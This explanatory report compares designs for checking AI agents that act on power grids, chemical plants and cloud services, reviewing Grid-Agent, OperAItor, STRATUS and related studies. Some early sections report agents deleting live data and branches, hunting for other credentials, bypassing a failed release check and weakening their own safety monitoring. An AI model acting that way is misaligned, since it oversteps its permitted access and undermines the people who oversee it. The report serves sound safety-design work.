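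Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells security software for AI. The count also can't be converted to a failure rate without the number of agents at work. Haranas attributes the largest outages of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, rather than to agents.

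None of these incidents happened at a utility, but regulators believe that using more AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

By contrast, people did approve the changes involved in a series of outages in November 2026. AI tools were finding security flaws faster than companies could safely fix them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched fixes to outages at several banks and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a fix "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Another expert said that staff didn't always have time to test every update fully. Forlini cautions that it is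 unclear what information the AI tools gave the people applying the fixes. If Shah is right, the approvers were much like a grid approver who reads the planner's summary but not the crew's clearance record.

### Permissions over the check itself

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples from the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are shared lines of work on a program's code. Another tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. A third met a login error and began searching settings and files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent must have found its own. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager". They understood what the user wanted and were trying to help, but took steps the user would not have approved.

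In another case, an agent tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and ran the command again with an option that skipped the check. The check could stop the agent only if the agent chose to respect it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. An agent should therefore have no permission to skip its own check, edit the check's rules or switch off the log. Anthropic instructs the model that approves its coding agent's actions to block changes to the agent's own permission settings. Giving the agent no access to those settings is safer still, because the protection then doesn't depend on the approver noticing the attempt.

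### Dividing duties or removing a permission

A second party could have stopped each of these deletions. In some cases, though, a narrower permission would have done so more cheaply.

| Incident | Division of duties that would have stopped it | Would removing a permission have worked as well? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | A second engineer approves any deletion in production | Only if someone else could still rebuild a live system when necessary |
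| Replit | A person outside the agent's session approves changes to live data | Yes. The agent was building an app and did not need to alter live records |
| PocketOS | The account's owner confirms the deletion on Railway's website | Yes. A token that worked only for domains could not have deleted the volume |
| Anthropic's deleted branches | The user approves the exact list of branches | Only if the task did not call for deleting any remote branches |
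| Anthropic's attempted migrations | A database engineer approves each migration | Yes, if the agent's task was confined to development |

When an agent's job never calls for a dangerous action, removing the permission is better than requiring approval, because it adds no step to the agent's work and doesn't depend on an approver staying alert. This was true at Replit and PocketOS, the two cases in which the most data was at stake. A separate database would have prevented the loss at Replit, and a narrower token would have prevented it at PocketOS. Both are least-privilege measures, and neither requires three agents with separate credentials.

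The AWS case is different because somebody has to be able to rebuild a broken environment. If only engineers had that permission, Kiro could plan a rebuild but not carry it out, so removing the agent's permission would also divide the duty. The engineer would still have to check what the deletion affects, or the result could resemble November's patches.

Railway delays deletions by 48 hours so that a customer can cancel a mistaken one before it takes effect. This avoids most of the harm without removing the permission to delete. It works for stored data because delaying a deletion does little harm. It would not work for the agent trying to relieve the north feeder, because the overload has to be relieved in less than two days. The utility can't simply remove that agent's permission to close ties either, since closing them is part of its job.

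## Grid-Agent: planning, executing and checking changes to a simulated power grid

A utility that lets an agent operate switches needs a way to check each plan before the agent carries it out. Engineers can already do this with a simulator that calculates how a change would affect voltages and currents. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five agents built around such a simulator. It's a useful test case because separate agents plan the changes, try them on a copy of the network and judge the result.

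### Limits, power flow and the available actions

Engineers model a grid as a set of buses joined by lines and transformers. A bus is a point where lines meet and where generators or customers connect. Grid-Agent looks for three kinds of violation:

- The voltage at a bus is too high or too low. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, allow 5% above or below the nominal value.
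- A line or transformer carries more than its rating, which can overheat it.
- A bus has lost its connection to the main grid, which often cuts off its power entirely.

Closing one switch can change the flow on many lines, because power divides among all the available paths. At each bus $i$, the net active power $P_i$ has to satisfy

$$P_i = V_i \sum_j V_j \left[ G_{ij}\cos(\delta_i - \delta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\delta_i - \delta_j) \right]$$

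Here $V$ is the size of the voltage at a bus, $\delta$ is its phase angle (its timing relative to other buses), and $G$ and $B$ describe the electrical properties of the lines. A power-flow solver finds voltages and angles that satisfy this equation and a similar one for reactive power at every bus at once. An ordinary program can then compare the results with the limits.

Grid-Agent can open or close designated switches, cut the load at some buses by up to a fixed fraction, and add a limited number of batteries, which supply or absorb power. Adding batteries is easier in a simulator than in a control room, where an operator dealing with an immediate overload can usually only use batteries that are already connected.

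### One cycle of the five agents

The topology agent reads the network data and lists the violations. The planner, a language model, receives this list with a description of the network and the permitted actions. Its prompt gives the order in which to try them: switching first, then batteries, and cutting customers' load last. The planner must output a machine-readable list of commands.

The executor turns the commands into solver calls on a sandboxed copy of the network. It first checks that each call is well formed and won't immediately make the solver fail. The validator then runs a new power-flow analysis to check whether the plan has removed the violations without causing others. If closing a tie relieved one line but overloaded its neighbour, for example, the validator would detect the new overload, restore the copy to its earlier state and request another plan. Once a plan passes,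 the summarizer explains it in plain language and saves the case as training data for the language model.

The validator checks changes after the executor has made them. That would be too late on a live grid, but Grid-Agent's executor changes only a copy. The validator could therefore approve plans for real switching, although Grid-Agent does no real switching itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the roles as stages of a workflow and don't give them separate credentials. A utility would have to add an executor that can operate real switches and accepts only the exact plan the validator passed.

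The described rollback is also in doubt, because Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode for the whole procedure has no step that restores the network after a failed plan. Each round starts with the network as the previous round left it. When the rounds run out, the program returns the network as it stands, even if violations remain. The actual software may well include the missing step, but an engineer who rebuilt Grid-Agent from the pseudocode would leave it out.

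### Results on three test networks

Zhang and colleagues used three standard networks, named after the engineering associations IEEE and CIGRE, and deliberately created several violations at once.

| Network | Controllable elements | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 30-bus (transmission) | 3 | Two voltage violations with three overloads; a simpler case of overloading |
| CIGRE medium-voltage (distribution) | 9 | 14 violations at once; a fault that isolates 5 buses |
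| IEEE 69-bus (distribution) | 8 | 18 violations at once; 29 violations at once; a fault that isolates 13 buses |

Grid-Agent was tested with six models as the planner, while the rest of the system stayed the same. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved every scenario. The two smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, resolved 63% and 44%. GPT-4.1 nano hardly ever cut load, which may explain why it failed in scenarios that required load cuts. These are all 2025 models, so the failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

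Gemini 2.5 Flash took under 6 seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took over 16. Even the slower runs would fit within the minute that fully automatic switching typically takes, but a real network has far more buses, and a human approver would add time.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so the 100% scores are hard to interpret. They must have repeated some scenarios or used others beyond the seven in the table, because neither 63% nor 44% corresponds to a whole number of successes out of seven.

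### What the tests leave out

These scores measure the planner far more than the validator. A scenario counts as resolved when the simulated network has no violations left, which is also what the validator checks. If the validator passed a plan that was dangerous for a reason outside the simulation, the plan would still count as a success. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the validator passed bad plans or stopped good ones. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study power systems, has a better design for evaluating a validator because it tests an agent's claims against engineering checks that the agent cannot see.

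The experiment also can't show whether five roles work better than one. Testing this would require giving an integrated agent the same model, solver and rollback, and running both designs on the same scenarios. Another useful test would remove the validator and count how many bad plans got through.

The comparison also omits conventional software. Nine on-off switches have only 512 possible settings, so an ordinary program might have solved some of these scenarios by trying them all. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with standard optimization methods to future work and present Grid-Agent as an exploration rather than a finished product.

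### GridDebugAgent, a single agent with a simulator

GridDebugAgent, which Rojas and colleagues built for their July 2026 tutorial, comes closest to the missing integrated agent. It is a single GPT-4o agent with tools for reading the network, running simulations, changing equipment settings and saving snapshots. An ordinary program first classifies the fault. The agent then proposes a repair, applies it to the simulated network, runs a power flow and tries again if violations remain, for up to 50 rounds.

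In one example, disconnecting a line left two buses 7% and 9% above their nominal voltage. The agent lowered the voltage settings of two generators to 5% above nominal, reran the power flow and found no violations.

Rojas and colleagues compared GridDebugAgent with a language model that had one attempt at a repair and no simulator. They tested both in 13 scenarios on each of three IEEE networks.

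| Network | Repaired by one-step model | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Violations at start | Left by one-step model | Left by GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 | 36 | 8 |
| 30-bus | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 | 122 | 67 |
| 57-bus | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 | 317 | 162 |
| All | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 | 497 | 475 | 237 |

The rise from 3 repairs to 17 came with a simulator and repeated attempts, without a second agent. Much of Grid-Agent's success may also come from simulation and repeated attempts. GridDebugAgent did worse on larger networks, where it made more tool calls (an average of 42.5 on the largest and 13 on the smallest) and often ran out of rounds.

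GridDebugAgent's 44% and Grid-Agent's 100% are not a fair basis for judging single agents, because the two sets of tests share only the 30-bus network and use different faults and models. Grid-Agent can also add batteries, while GridDebugAgent can adjust generators. Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare two agents directly.

The more relevant difference is who can stop a bad repair. GridDebugAgent runs its own power-flow check and decides when it has finished, so with the same tools on a live grid it could act on a plan it had misjudged. In the test, Rojas and colleagues reran the power flow on the final network, so the agent got no credit for falsely claiming a repair. A utility could use the same calculation as a rule-based gate before any command goes out, which would divide the duties without adding a second AI model.

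Rojas and colleagues also compare their own systems with eight published designs. They rate Grid-Agent's verification "partial" because it has a validation step but no defined safe failure, which would mean withholding the result and reporting why the check failed. Grid-Agent's pseudocode supports that criticism, since it returns a network whether or not the repair worked. Rojas and colleagues rate only their own work as having both an explicit gate and safe failure. The criteria are sensible, but they chose the criteria and did the scoring themselves.

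### A crew that the simulator cannot see

The validator would probably approve closing the tie beside the repair crew, because it uses the same network model as the planner, and that model wrongly shows the crew's stretch of line as live. In the simulation, closing the tie relieves the north feeder and leaves every voltage within its limits. The planner's and validator's errors are completely dependent because both come from the same wrong data, which a more accurate solver wouldn't correct.

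Correcting the network model could even make matters worse. If the model showed the crew's stretch of line as dead, Grid-Agent would list any bus there as disconnected, which it treats as a violation to repair. Closing the tie would reconnect the bus, and the validator would count this as an improvement. The system therefore needs data showing that the line is dead on purpose.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models can read maintenance reports and avoid switching near vulnerable points. This might help the planner, but their validator checks only the electrical result, which cannot show whether people are nearby. Their problem definition includes a fixed list of lines that the system may switch. A program could remove the tie from that list whenever the clearance record shows a crew nearby, and the executor could refuse commands for any switch not on the list. This would help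 protect the crew, and the power-flow check would still look for overloads.

The order of operations also matters. The agent in the tie-switch example closes the tie before it opens the switch halfway along the north feeder, so the two feeders are briefly connected. In Grid-Agent's pseudocode, the system analyses the network after every action, but only to determine whether it can stop early. A plan could therefore overload a line between steps and still pass if the final state was sound.

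### How far grid operators had gone by late 2026

Picault and Goubet work for RTE, which runs France's transmission grid. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), they propose a planner and several executors for grid studies, which test how the network would cope with events such as the loss of a line. A person approves the plan before the executors run any simulations. The tools available depend on the user's job, so operations staff could not use those that alter the network's structure. In early tests, an agent completed a multi-step study on models of RTE's full-size grids. These agents change simulations, and Picault and Goubet want a person to explicitly validate any critical action.

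The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) uses agents in daily operations, but not to control equipment. CAISO oversees reliability across much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission equipment out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that each night the agents analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies for human reviewers, who make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which supplies the system, and gives no error rate.

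Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that CAISO's operators began by testing four agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes the agents' suggestions as advisory. But a reviewer who reads the agents' flags before looking at a request is much like a nurse doing a primed check. The reviewer's final authority helps most when the reviewer also examines requests the agents did not flag.

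King (2026) reports in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* that utilities elsewhere in the United States also use AI for facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. According to Wilden, uneven or unauditable results limit its wider use. A post on Energy Central goes further and argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates the main grid, because engineers can't fully audit a language model or be sure that they have fixed a fault in it. This is a good reason to keep a language model from approving its own commands, but a weaker objection to a model that can only propose them to a separate gate.

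China has gone further in at least one county, Xinchang, where the regional power company State Grid Zhejiang is testing an AI dispatch agent. On 12 June 2026 solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent ordered hydropower units to stop and automatically changed how five lines were operating, which ended the reverse flow. The company trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results, so evidence about language models may not apply to it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not report whether a person or a separate program could have refused the commands.

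Xinchang appears to be an exception even in China. In July 2025, a human dispatcher in Jiaxing, also in Zhejiang, dealt with a fault during a typhoon with help from an AI system that China Daily (2025) describes as a decision-making aid. Gao Hongchao, a scientist who works on virtual power plants (groups of small energy sources run as one), says in Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that operators mostly use AI to assist their decisions. He says a grid that puts reliability first can't make full use of AI for dispatch.

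## Industrial plants: safety systems kept apart from the controller

Chemical plants and refineries divide duties between two systems rather than requiring someone to approve a plan. One runs the process. The other, which has no part in running it, monitors a few measurements and shuts the process down if any of them crosses a fixed limit. Engineers designed this arrangement to handle broken instruments and operator mistakes, but it works the same way when an AI agent chooses the settings.

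### Two systems on one tank

Suppose a pump fills a tank, and a controller reads a level gauge and adjusts the pump to keep the tank half full. Engineers call this the basic process control system. If the gauge sticks at half full, the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows, because its only reading looks normal.

A safety instrumented system prevents the overflow with a separate level sensor near the top of the tank, a separate computer that runs fixed logic, and a separate valve on the inlet pipe. When the level reaches the sensor, the logic closes the valve. Engineers say that the system has "tripped".

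IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reprints its 2003 edition. The current text, listed in iTeh Standards' *IEC 61511-1:2016+AMD1:2017 CSV*, is newer. The 2003 edition sets these conditions, among others:

- The controller must be independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the controller itself meets the standard.
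- The two systems may not share a device if its failure would upset the process and so create the need for a trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.
- Designers must look for causes that could disable several protections at once, such as dirt that plugs both the relief valves and the sensors.
- After a trip, the process stays in its safe state until someone resets the system.
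- Operators need a way to trip the plant by hand, such as an emergency stop button, that doesn't rely on the safety system's computer.

The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, reports that older safety systems typically had no connection to the controller, but that integrated systems are increasingly common. A few plants run the safety system and the controller on the same computer and rely on means other than physical separation to keep them apart, such as diverse hardware and software. If the two systems share engineering tools, an agent that can use those tools might be able to reprogram both. The 2003 edition requires that access to the ordinary control software not make a dangerous failure of the safety functions possible.

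### How much one layer counts for

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough protection. They take one accident at a time and list what could start it and what could stop it. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it can stop the accident by itself, doesn't depend on whatever started the accident or on another layer, and is open to testing and audit. The expected frequency of the accident is then

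$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{start}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots$$

where $f_{\text{start}}$ is how often something starts it and each $p$ is the probability that one layer fails when needed. An independent layer usually earns at least a factor of 10, meaning $p = 0.1$ or less. IEC 61511 grades safety functions by level. Level 1 reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, level 2 by up to 1,000 and level 3 by up to 10,000.

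Engineers may credit an ordinary controller with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10, and may not credit it at all for an accident that it started. They also may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If each such failure would overflow the tank, a safety function with $p = 0.01$ cuts overflows to about one in 1,100 years, provided that nothing disables both systems together.

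By the same reasoning, an AI agent that adjusts the controller would earn little credit as a layer of protection. It could also make accidents more frequent without changing the safety system, because every upset it caused would add to $f_{\text{start}}$.

### Why this is the strictest separation

Unlike an approver, the safety system receives no proposals and takes no instructions from the controller, so a planted sentence in a maintenance ticket or a well-argued request from an agent has no effect on it. If the controller orders the inlet valve to open during a trip, the valve stays closed. The safety system can only move the plant to the state that its designers defined as safe, and cannot start a pump or raise a temperature.

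The safety system doesn't approve individual actions, so the controller can act alone within the limits. An agent could ruin a batch or wear out a pump without tripping the safety system.

Protective relays do the same job on a power grid. A relay measures current and voltage at a substation and, if it detects a fault, opens the circuit breaker within a fraction of a second without waiting for the control centre. Relays are slightly less strict than plant safety systems, because many reclose the breaker after a pause in case the fault has cleared.

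If an agent closed the tie beside the repair crew, the crew's protective grounds would cause a short circuit, and a relay on the north feeder would cut the power almost at once. If the crew had not yet fitted the grounds, the relay might detect nothing unusual because, like Grid-Agent's validator, it checks only electrical quantities.

### Where it fails

A faulty sensor can trip the safety system and shut down a plant that is running normally. IEC 61511 requires designers to state how many needless trips they can accept, and many plants install three sensors and trip only when at least two detect a hazard. Needless trips cost money, and staff may be tempted to disable the protection to avoid them.

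Staff sometimes need to bypass a safety function to test it while the plant runs. The standard calls for an alarm during a bypass and a rule for ending it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a petrol tank's gauge stuck, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Nobody had fitted the padlock that kept the switch's test lever in its working position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

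A safety function exists only for a hazard that somebody identified in advance. Safe states can also be dangerous when they occur together. IEC 61511 gives the example of several units releasing gas to the same flare at once, which may be more gas than the flare can burn.

The most serious limitation for critical infrastructure is that some systems have no safe state to move to. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line protects that line, but the current moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them too. During the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada, relays disconnected some heavily loaded lines that had no fault, which helped the blackout spread. Cutting a hospital's power can kill patients, so many operating theatres use an isolated supply that sounds an alarm at the first insulation fault and keeps the power on. In such places someone has to weigh one harm against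 another, and fixed limits are poorly suited to that.

### Google's cooling system

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and staff applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI would control the cooling directly. The system used neural networks to predict energy use and contained no language model.

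According to the trade news site Cooling Post, Google's cooling AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose the actions that would use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system verified them before carrying them out. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that a person could also take over if an action seemed too risky.

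The AI therefore planned actions, and the local control system both approved and executed them. A bad action had to pass both checks to take effect, but the second check was part of the equipment that ran the cooling, so it wasn't independent in the way a safety instrumented system is.

### Language models as plant operators

Researchers at Imperial College London have since used language models as the planner. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) proposed testing each action on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant, before sending it to the real plant. A validator agent would judge the result, and another agent would help the planner revise a rejected action.

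Their trial was much simpler and used no digital twin. For 40 minutes the agents had to switch a small heater on below 25°C and off above 27°C, a rule that a household thermostat applies without error. The validator checked each choice against that rule. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 60% to 85%, leaving 62 wrong choices out of 423, and GPT-4o's from 99.6% to 99.8%. GPT-4 reached 96%, but the temperature was outside the range for 22 of the 40 minutes, partly because the model took so long to decide.

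In a follow-up paper, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a map of permitted steps, and a checker tested each step. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five retries, while a small Llama model succeeded only 30% of the time on the largest maps. In a second task, GPT-3.5 controlled two heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz call its performance similar to that of a standard controller, but its average error was about a third larger than the standard controller's on the real heaters and three times as large in simulation.

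The system was designed to hand control to a cautious fallback or a person if no proposal passed. A plant would need that fallback, but in the heater test the system instead applied the best available action when the retries ran out. Grid-Agent's pseudocode has the same weakness.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, require that the model never has authority to execute actions, that an engineered fallback takes over when the model runs out of attempts, and that the plant's existing safety systems keep priority over it. They also compare two kinds of check. A program that tests whether a step is permitted takes almost no time but ignores physics, so it may accept a temperature that the cooling system cannot reach. A simulation catches that error but takes longer.

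### Four checks on one simulated plant

The most informative test so far is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulated a plant that makes acetone and has 11 safety functions that the agents could not change or bypass. An agent could adjust targets, change the feed rate, start a spare pump or request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling. The agent faced 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop.

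The researchers first ran each model with only a check that the plant could accept the command. They then ran it with four kinds of approver: a second call to the same model, a simulation of the next 30 minutes, fixed rules about evidence and procedure, and those rules combined with a simulation. The table gives the number of plant stops.

| Planner | No check | Same model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
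|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Even unchecked agents prevented many stops. Having a model approve its own proposals made little difference or made things worse. The rules helped the weakest model most, though perhaps not by blocking bad actions. When a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama model did nothing, while the version with rules started the spare within 2.5 minutes, possibly because filling in the form the rules required prompted it to act. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops mean little. All four models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

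An agent could also make a fault worse. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and the unchecked GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The safety system stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. Every scenario contained a fault, so the test can't show how often an agent would disturb a healthy plant.

In a separate test with proposals written to be inadmissible, the rules blocked only 12 of 20. Safety functions also have physical limits. In some scenarios a vent valve could open only a fifth of the way, so a trip that ordered it fully open had little effect.

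Two assumptions make the simulation check look better than it would in a real plant. The check used an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no real plant has an exact copy of itself. The simulated plant's clock also stopped while the agents worked. With Mistral 7B and the simulation check, a decision took 405 seconds on average. After one pump failure, the plant would have stopped in about 414 seconds, so on a running plant the approved action would probably have come too late.

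A gate can also block good actions if its designers put the limits in the wrong place. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, placed a rule-based gate between a language model and a simulated distillation column. The gate simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and tested nine constraints. It intervened 590 times in the main statistical test, 534 of them because the column's normal target lay exactly on a safety limit. The gate did correct 318 harmful proposals, but at one operating point it blocked the agent from the start, even though the agent was behaving well.

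Rosenthal also found that the ungated agent moved the column to a new target better than a standard controller did, but accumulated about ten times as much error when holding the column steady against disturbances. That supports leaving moment-to-moment control to conventional software.

### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom addressed AI in such plants in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

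The agencies are less strict about other decisions. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and log the AI under its own identity. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. The NSA, one of the nine agencies, also advises using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

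The guidance is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office and business systems. Applying the guidance also requires deciding what counts as a safety decision. An agent like those in *OperAItor* does not act on any safety function, yet its choice of target level can determine whether the plant trips. A person required to approve each of its actions would sometimes have less than seven minutes to decide.

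## Cloud repair: one agent compared with several

A chemical plant can usually stop safely while someone works out what went wrong, but a cloud service that stops has already failed its customers, and time spent on approval can lengthen the outage. The integrated agent therefore looks most attractive in cloud repair. It reads the logs, forms a theory and acts on it without briefing another agent, so nothing is lost in a handover and nobody waits. This also leaves a single record of what the agent saw and did.

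### STRATUS and its undo rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help. A detection agent detects a failure, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, a mitigation agent repairs it, and an undo agent reverses repairs that didn't work. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent writes the plan, turns it into commands and runs them, so STRATUS is still an integrated agent when it makes changes.

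Its main protection is a rule that a failed repair must leave the service no worse. STRATUS gives each state $s$ of the service a severity score:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$'s are positive weights. A complete crash has an infinite score. The mitigation agent records the state, runs up to 20 commands and compares the scores before and after. If the score has risen, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. The score after any attempt therefore can't exceed the score when the failure began.

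This guarantee requires that only one agent changes the service at a time and that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't reverse and makes some others reversible, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that exact reversal is hard when a command affects an application's own data or something outside the cloud.

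The guarantee also doesn't apply during a repair. In one example, a faulty upgrade raises the score from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the score of 30, but the fault may affect customers before it is undone.

The rule would not protect the crew beside the tie switch. Closing the tie would clear the overload alert, so the score would fall and the undo agent would leave the switch closed. Even if the score rose, the agent would reopen the switch only after the current had reached the crew.

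### Where the advantage came from

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that put faults into running cloud applications. The table shows the 13 repair problems in one of them, AIOpsLab. Every agent used GPT-4o.

| Agent | Repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3 of 13 | 46 s | $0.11 |
| AIOpsLab's own agent | 6 of 13 | 223 s | $0.21 |
| STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 s | $0.88 |
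| STRATUS, one attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |

STRATUS, which uses several agents, repaired 50% more faults than its nearest rival, at about four times the cost. But when limited to one attempt, it did worse than ReAct, a single agent. Its advantage came from trying again from a clean state, which doesn't require several agents. The undo agent works backwards through a list of recorded commands, and a single agent could do the same by calling a program. Chen and colleagues did not test that design.

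On the second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%) at an average cost of $6.11, while the benchmark's own agent solved about 9%. Eight of STRATUS's successes came from restarting programs, which happened to remove the artificial fault. Restarting wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. STRATUS also solved 9 problems without its undo agent.

By 2026 STRATUS had lost most of its advantage over a single agent. Several of its designers worked on *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which compared STRATUS with the coding agent Claude Code on 90 problems. With both using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% and Claude Code 75.6%. When the researchers added minor, unrelated disturbances like those in a real data centre, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code's was little changed at 76.3%. The gap under these conditions was widest on 13 problems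 of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, of which STRATUS repaired 30.8% and Claude Code 76.9%.

STRATUS did use fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which providers charge for). Without disturbances, it used about 0.8 million per problem, compared with 1.5 million for Claude Code, because it filters the logs first. The two systems also differ in their tools and instructions, so the test can't isolate the effect of having several agents.

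### Teams and single agents with equal resources

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of using several agents instead of one by giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and task, with nine models and four kinds of team. In the first kind, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with discussion among the agents.

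The table compares the first two kinds of team with a single agent. The changes are relative, so +81% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a coordinator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 0 | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
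| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. But to craft an item in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts it, and each step depends on the one before. Teams split this work into pointless subtasks and spent their budget on messages. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

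In cloud repair, several agents can search logs and measurements at once, but the repair itself is a sequence in which each command depends on the result of the last. A sensible design might therefore use several agents to investigate and only one to make changes, as STRATUS does. The most similar task in the table is command-line work, where a coordinator made results worse. However, Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for that task, too few to measure small differences.

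Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems alone. This was the study's most robust finding, and it suggests that teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors spread. They put error amplification at 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how many tasks failed. Overall, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, teams with a coordinator 46.3% and independent agents 37.0%. The coordinator's checks therefore prevented most of the damage that independent work caused, but the team did no better than one agent and needed about 28 turns of reasoning instead of 7.

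### Newer comparisons and lost context

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect losses in handovers. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the first agent has read, and $M$ the message it writes from that for a second agent. Then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it came from. In tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat teams that had the same budget for reasoning.

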